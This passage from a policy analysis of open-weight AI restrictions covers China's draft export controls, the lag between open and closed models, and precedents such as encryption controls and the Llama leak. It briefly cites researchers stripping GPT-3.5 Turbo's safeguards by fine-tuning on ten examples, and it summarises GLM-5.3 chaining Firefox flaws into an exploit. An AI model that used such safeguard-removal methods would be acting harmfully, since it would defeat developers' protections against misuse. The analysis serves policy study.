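DeepSeek's V3 could be exported freely under the draft rules today. DeepSeek's newer models are also below 2 trillion parameters, but they became the most requested models on OpenRouter in August, which could put them in the top ten for worldwide use.

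Developers could also fairly easily influence whether a model meets the tests. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could design a model with just under 2 trillion parameters. Akin says that a model's ranking counts at the time of export, and a new model has no ranking until others can use it. A developer that published its weights on the first day might therefore escape the ranking test. One that offered an API first, as Moonshot did with K3, could top a leaderboard before it released the weights, so the rule would discourage staged release.

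Large companies can't avoid the size test for long if they keep building bigger models. The Straits Times reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

### What counts as an export

The Commerce Ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to the ministry's published answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the controls would not cover foreign customers who use a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or other online software. They also would not cover lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device. Neither use gives the customer the technology behind the full model.

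The US government took nearly the opposite approach in June, when it treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's closed models as an export. The Chinese rule is easier to defend because it depends on where the weights are.

Under the draft, a Chinese developer exports a model if it gives the weights to a foreign company, even if it keeps the intellectual property, or if it runs the model on a server abroad. It can get an automatic licence to run the model abroad if it owns the server or otherwise keeps the risk low.

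The draft controls would not apply to technology already made public through open release or academic papers. Every existing copy of Kimi K3 would therefore be exempt, including copies in China. The exclusion would not cover the first upload of a new model, because its weights aren't public until then. For first uploads, the ministry promises "automatic licences and other facilitation measures" and says developers can essentially go ahead as soon as they have reported the export.

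Under these rules, a Chinese developer could offer a restricted model to foreign customers in three ways, each with different licensing requirements. Selling access from servers in China would require no licence under the model entry. Publishing the weights would require an automatic licence. Selling unpublished weights to a single foreign company, such as Amazon, could require a full review, even though Amazon could freely download the same files after a public release.

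The draft rules give developers a small legal reason to keep their models closed and sell access from servers in China. Doing so would hurt most of them commercially, because they have few chips to serve foreign customers and many of those customers don't trust a Chinese API. The draft doesn't change either of these reasons for publishing weights.

Two gaps could still make publication harder. The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, so they wouldn't help a developer whose model had used core data. The ministry also didn't define open source in its answers. A release under the MIT licence would presumably qualify, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence restricts large hosting companies, and it isn't clear whether officials would treat such a release as open source.

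### The registration duty already in force

The licence requirement is only a proposal, but on 16 October the ministry also introduced a requirement to register exports of the 40 technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the government had imposed such a requirement while still collecting comments.

A company has to register before it does any of the following:

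- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad
- authorises someone abroad to use it
- comes under the control of a foreign owner, if it owns the technology
- takes any other step that the ministry later specifies

The registration duty also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. Registration is separate from permission to export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe the purpose of registration as learning what companies export and guarding against risks. ChinaTalk also expects the data to help officials decide what to license.

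The rule on foreign owners responds to a recent case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The companies had to reverse the deal after a Chinese security review. Under the new rule, a similar company that had moved its headquarters abroad would still have to register before such a sale, and might need an export licence once the catalogue is final.

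Publishing weights fits these headings less obviously, because the developer signs no contract with the people who download them. But the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The authorities also seem to expect developers to register. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a 22 October report by the CCTV commentary account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad.

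### Reactions at home and abroad

The ministry says it consulted research institutes, industry groups and the main companies before publishing the draft. It describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The state newspaper Global Times defended the draft as normal international practice in *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*. It also complained that American investment rules had pushed Chinese companies to move abroad, including an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and transferred its team and technology to the United States. That complaint explains the concern with ownership but has little to do with public releases.

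A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), was more open about strategy. It called the listed technologies core Chinese assets and said China now had leverage to match American control over chips and chipmaking equipment. It predicted that ordinary cooperation would continue.

Foreign analysts took the draft more seriously than the ministry's description suggested. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance", because Beijing had chosen industries in which China has a growing advantage. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw it as a response to Western rules on sovereignty over technology. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) noted that Indian companies that rely on DeepSeek and Alibaba can't be sure of future releases.

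The draft rule also gave companies a reason to publish quickly, because weights made public before the final rule takes effect would be exempt. A developer with a very large model nearly ready could avoid the licence by releasing it before then. The draft may therefore have encouraged some early releases, possibly with less time for testing.

Comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. The previous full revision took about a year. According to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), the ministry published a draft at the end of 2022 and the final catalogue on 21 December 2023. Between the two, it removed more entries and, after hearing from industry, narrowed or clarified some of those on frontier technology. If the new revision took as long, the registration duty would remain in force until about October 2027, and the tests for large models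 could change before then.

### A turn away from open release, or a form to fill in

The draft can be read as the start of a retreat from open weights. It would give China its first specific power over the weights of its best models, and officials could refuse permission to companies that need it. The ranking test is vague enough to cover almost any model that officials want to examine. The final text could drop the promise of automatic licences, or the government could withdraw it later if relations with Washington worsened or an open model caused serious harm. The draft also resembles Chen's scheme, in which most technology is free, frontier models are under export controls and the most sensitive technology is kept in China.

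But the draft is milder than Chen's scheme on the point that matters most for open weights, because it offers an automatic licence instead of the security assessment he proposed for frontier releases. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes no condition for refusing one. The ministry also promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which fits its wish to spread Chinese models. On this reading, developers will have to tell the state what they publish but will otherwise carry on as before.

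Events since October support the milder reading, though not conclusively. The report about DeepSeek and MiniMax comes from state media, which have an interest in showing that the system works, and it doesn't name the models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November is better evidence, because the model is well above the size threshold and the registration duty was already in force. But registration is only a record, so the release doesn't show how officials would handle a licence application.

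Beijing's reasons for supporting open weights also still apply. Chinese developers lack chips, and the American rule of November will make it harder for them to rent computing power abroad. Foreign customers still want to run Chinese models on their own servers. A general retreat from open release would therefore hurt China considerably now, but it would hurt less if Chinese companies obtained more chips and built models good enough to sell at a high price.

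For now, the draft looks more like a power officials can use if needed than a decision to stop open releases. Alibaba's planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters could test this. If Alibaba releases the weights of one soon after filing a form, the system is working as the ministry described it. But if it keeps them private, outsiders may not learn whether officials objected or managers preferred the revenue, as they reportedly did in the dispute over Qwen.

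## Whether restrictions reduce access

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have enforced a general ban on publishing model weights. Zhou reported in October that the US federal government had not imposed one. The European and American state laws allow publication, and under China's October draft, developers who publish would receive licences automatically. Nobody can therefore directly observe what a general ban would achieve. The indirect evidence comes from measurements of how far open models trail closed ones, and from earlier restrictions on encryption software, chips, closed models and apps.

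### How long a restriction delays access

A capability becomes public when the first developer publishes weights that have it. A restriction can postpone that date only if it binds that developer, and only until someone outside the restriction publishes an equivalent model or someone inside it leaks one. If tᵢ is the date on which developer i would publish without any restriction, and L is the date of a leak, then

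delay = min(earliest tᵢ among unrestricted developers, L) − earliest tᵢ among all developers.

Suppose a closed American model acquires a dangerous cyber skill on 1 January 2027. Without restrictions, a Chinese company would publish an open model with the same skill on 1 June, an American company on 1 August and a European company on 1 February 2028. These dates are invented, but placing the Chinese release before the American one matches 2026, when Chinese companies published most of the strongest open models.

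| Who may not publish | When the skill becomes public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 June 2027 | None |
| American companies | 1 June 2027 | None |
| Chinese companies | 1 August 2027 | 2 months |
| Chinese and American companies | 1 February 2028 | 8 months |
| Chinese and American companies, with a leak on 1 October 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 4 months |
| Companies in all three places | When someone else publishes or leaks it | Unknown |

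The American ban alone doesn't delay access, because the Chinese company publishes first anyway. If an American company were ahead and ready on 1 May, for example, the ban would delay access by a month. A joint restriction delays access by much more than the sum of the delays from each national ban alone, because the world then has to wait for a developer that is far behind.

Leaks shorten the delay. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone leaks the restricted model, the average delay under the joint restriction falls from 8 months to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷ ≈ 5.7 months. Even if every developer obeyed a ban, the average delay would be only 1/0.1 = 10 months. A strict ban would therefore also need strict security for the unpublished files.

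The formula is too simple because it holds each developer's release date fixed. Many American open models are adapted from Chinese ones, so a restriction on Chinese publishers could delay American releases too. A restriction could also give an unrestricted company a reason to release sooner, because the company would have fewer competitors.

Attackers may also get the capability they want from a closed model before any weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study in which researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. OpenAI can close such gaps, but a ban on publishing weights delays attackers little if closed models are poorly guarded.

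### How far open models trail closed ones

In the example, even without restrictions, the skill becomes public five months after the closed model acquires it. Defenders can use this time to prepare, and a successful restriction would give them more.

Epoch AI estimates the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not yet significantly better. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months they had estimated for January 2023 to October 2025.

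The four-month figure is based on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. The index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model five months older, scored 153.5. But Kimi's plausible scores ranged from 148 to 159, so the two could easily have been level. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

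The true lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. The index also excludes unreleased models, and closed laboratories don't always release their best ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyber skills alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the results are better evidence about ordinary hacking skills than about rare ones.

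AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier, so on this test V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than the four to seven months in AISI's summary. The network had no active defenders, and AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such networks.

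AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index and trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. The gap may have widened again, or Epoch and AISI may just use different tests.

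Other measurements vary too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a calculation on a personal website, used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis and put GLM-5.2 behind the closed model it matched by 3.4 months. In Pogorelec's account of tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which was eight or nine months older.

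| Test | Open model | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| General index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
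| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Multi-stage attacks | GLM-5.3 | 8 to 9 months | Pogorelec |

An average can also hide large differences between capabilities. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a machine-learning benchmark, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek's R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up.

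One recent test suggests that a company can't keep a skill rare for long by withholding its own model. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran these tests, and its only obvious reason to make a competitor's model look as good as its own would be to support its case for safety rules. On Anthropic's harder private benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in only 4% of tasks.

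A capability also becomes cheaper to use once open-weight models have it. At the developers' own prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### What defenders can do with the time

Some defenders already seem to be using early access to closed models to find and fix flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosed vulnerabilities spiked after Claude Mythos appeared, and presents this as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale. But a disclosed flaw is still dangerous until users install the fix.

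An experiment with Firefox shows how much this last step matters. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser and the later public changes to its code. The model identified the security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and combined several flaws into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. This worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, and Epoch AI puts the cost at roughly $1,000. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000.

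The researchers advise software companies to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. A browser company could make both changes within a few months. A hospital with old equipment may need years, because it often has to wait for the manufacturer or replace the machine. Similarly, Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

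In biology, where defences take longer to build, a few extra months might at most let more DNA suppliers start screening their orders.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The closest precedent for restricting weights is the American control on exporting encryption software, which was as easy to copy as a model. In the 1990s companies needed a licence to export strong encryption but could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

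Foreigners who wanted strong encryption had little trouble getting it despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later exported the source code of a new version legally as a printed book, then scanned the pages in Europe. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies had complained for years about lost sales, and in January 2000 the government allowed them to export most consumer encryption, regardless of strength, after a single review.

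The controls therefore hardly delayed determined users, but they probably did affect ordinary ones. Most people keep whatever encryption comes with their browser, and the export versions of American browsers came with weak encryption. This may have helped American intelligence agencies for several years. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to fall back on the old export-strength keys, which their programmers had never removed.

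A good programmer could write an encryption program alone, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. Governments would therefore need to regulate only a few developers to restrict weights, at least until training gets much cheaper. But the United States led the world in software when it restricted encryption, whereas in 2026 its open models were often weaker than Chinese ones.

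### Chip controls and efficient Chinese models

Export controls on chips apply at an earlier stage, when a developer still needs hardware that it can't copy. Since October 2022 they have made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, but the companies have learned to use less computation. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia designed with slower connections to comply with the first version of the rules. V3 uses a small share of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

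In one example of this efficiency, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's data. The totals were about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5.

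The controls may have encouraged this efficiency, but they weren't the only reason for it. All developers want to save computation, and later developers can learn from others' published methods or, as American officials allege, from the outputs of their models. The controls may also have kept Chinese models further behind than they would otherwise have been, but nobody knows how good Kimi would be if Moonshot could buy as many chips as OpenAI.

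Some chips reached China despite the controls. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, served Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Washington restricted such rentals only in November 2026, four years after the first controls. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the new rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to any customer in five more countries, beyond the roughly 40 already covered.

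In the invented example, suppose chip controls delay the Chinese release by six months, from 1 June to 1 December 2027. The skill still becomes public on 1 August, when the American company publishes, so the controls delay it by only two months. If the United States also stops its own companies from publishing, the delay is the full six months. An American ban can therefore make chip controls more effective even if it would achieve nothing on its own.

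But chip controls can also make open release more attractive to a company that has too few chips to serve its customers. Moonshot had this shortage with Kimi K3. The controls may therefore have led Chinese companies to train fewer large models but release a larger share of them openly.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The American order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows how completely a government can cut off access to a closed model. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam notes, and most customers had no access for 18 days. The order targeted foreigners, but Americans also lost access, including those who used the models to find flaws in their own software.

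The order also made open models look more reliable. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that prominent people in Silicon Valley were praising the model. Haitham Mengad, whose start-up makes AI music tools, told Dawn that losing Fable was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said a product built around a single frontier model becomes less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear.

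These founders' reactions don't show that the order caused a large shift. American closed models had been losing share on OpenRouter since January, and Dawn says open models were already gaining because closed ones were getting more expensive. GLM-5.2 would have attracted attention even without the order. The order probably sped up a change that had already started, but there isn't enough evidence to say by how much.

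The episode is evidence that if a government makes one capable model unavailable, customers will look for another, and some will choose one that no government can withdraw. It is a poor guide to how a ban on publishing weights would work, because Anthropic, unlike Z.ai, could switch its models off.

### App bans and the Llama leak

Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, and Australia and Taiwan barred the app from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

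These measures could reduce the personal data that reached China, which was their main purpose, but they did not affect R1's weights. Microsoft had added the model to its cloud service the day before the Italian order, so a company could use R1 without sending anything to DeepSeek. The app bans support the case for restricting a company's online service, but they do not show that a government can keep people from using models the company has published.

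Controlled access can fail quickly, as it did with Meta's first Llama model. Meta offered the model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and by 3 March someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Within about a week of that, a programmer had published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies continued to circulate. In late May, an institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-40B, a roughly comparable model, so the leak made this level of capability public less than three months early.

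No leak of the weights of a flagship GPT or Claude model is publicly known. But customers can leak weights too. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access leaked one of Mistral's models in January 2024. A plan to give verified researchers the weights of a dangerous model would therefore need much better security than Meta had in 2023. Even good security against leaks may not stop a foreign intelligence service, which could steal the weights and keep them secret.

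### Whether restrictions achieve their aims

A restriction that fails to prevent misuse may still achieve something else its supporters want.

An American ban on publishing model weights would do little on its own to reduce misuse. A joint restriction by the United States and China might add several months to the lag, which would help more against cyber attacks than against biological weapons. Rules for hosting providers could still catch careless attackers.

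Withholding American open models can't slow Chinese developers much if those developers already have better ones. Chip controls are more promising, since Chinese companies are clearly short of computing power and have tried hard to get more. But how far Chinese models lag also depends on many other things, so even a long lag wouldn't prove that the controls work.

A ban on Chinese models in government agencies would help reduce dependence on them, at least where officials can detect their use. A ban on American open releases would work against this aim by removing some of the models that private companies could switch to.

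A ban on hosting and business use of Chinese models would probably do more to protect the revenue of companies that sell closed models than to prevent attacks. Criminals would ignore the ban, while large companies and hosting providers, the customers and competitors that matter most to OpenAI or Anthropic, would obey it. The protection would be incomplete, however, because American open models such as Amazon's Ergo would still limit prices.

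### What restrictions cost

Some research requires the weights themselves. AISI says its Model Transparency team depends on them for part of its safety work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that finding vulnerabilities in open models can also reveal vulnerabilities in closed ones, so outside researchers can improve the safety of models they are not allowed to inspect. An exemption for researchers would preserve some of this work but favour researchers at well-known institutions over unaffiliated ones.

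A restriction would also weaken the competition that keeps prices down for start-ups and other customers. If it stopped only American developers from publishing open models, some of their users would probably switch to Chinese ones.

Poorer countries could lose more from restrictions, because they have few other ways to use AI that they control. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of the cloud regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A country without them can download a small open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of speakers of minority languages who fine-tune a model to work better in their language.

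Gomes also argues that restrictions would push people towards unapproved tools, foreign services and smuggled hardware that nobody can monitor. This is plausible, but his evidence is indirect. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden AI tools. This shows that people evade workplace rules, but not that a limit on open weights would make them do so more often. The smuggling he cites was a response to controls on chips.

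How much a restriction would harm poorer countries also depends on how capable a model must be before the restriction applies. People there mostly run small models, so a limit on only the few most capable ones would leave their current tools available. It could still hurt them later, since developers often make small models by distilling large ones.

Gomes would rather put the controls into the chips. Chips could let a regulator verify what kind of work they were doing, and block large jobs that nobody had approved, while the weights remained free to download. This would avoid some of the drawbacks of a publication ban, but the chips already in use don't have such controls, and small models run on ordinary computers. Poorer countries would also have to trust whoever approved the jobs, so he wants an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee the system.
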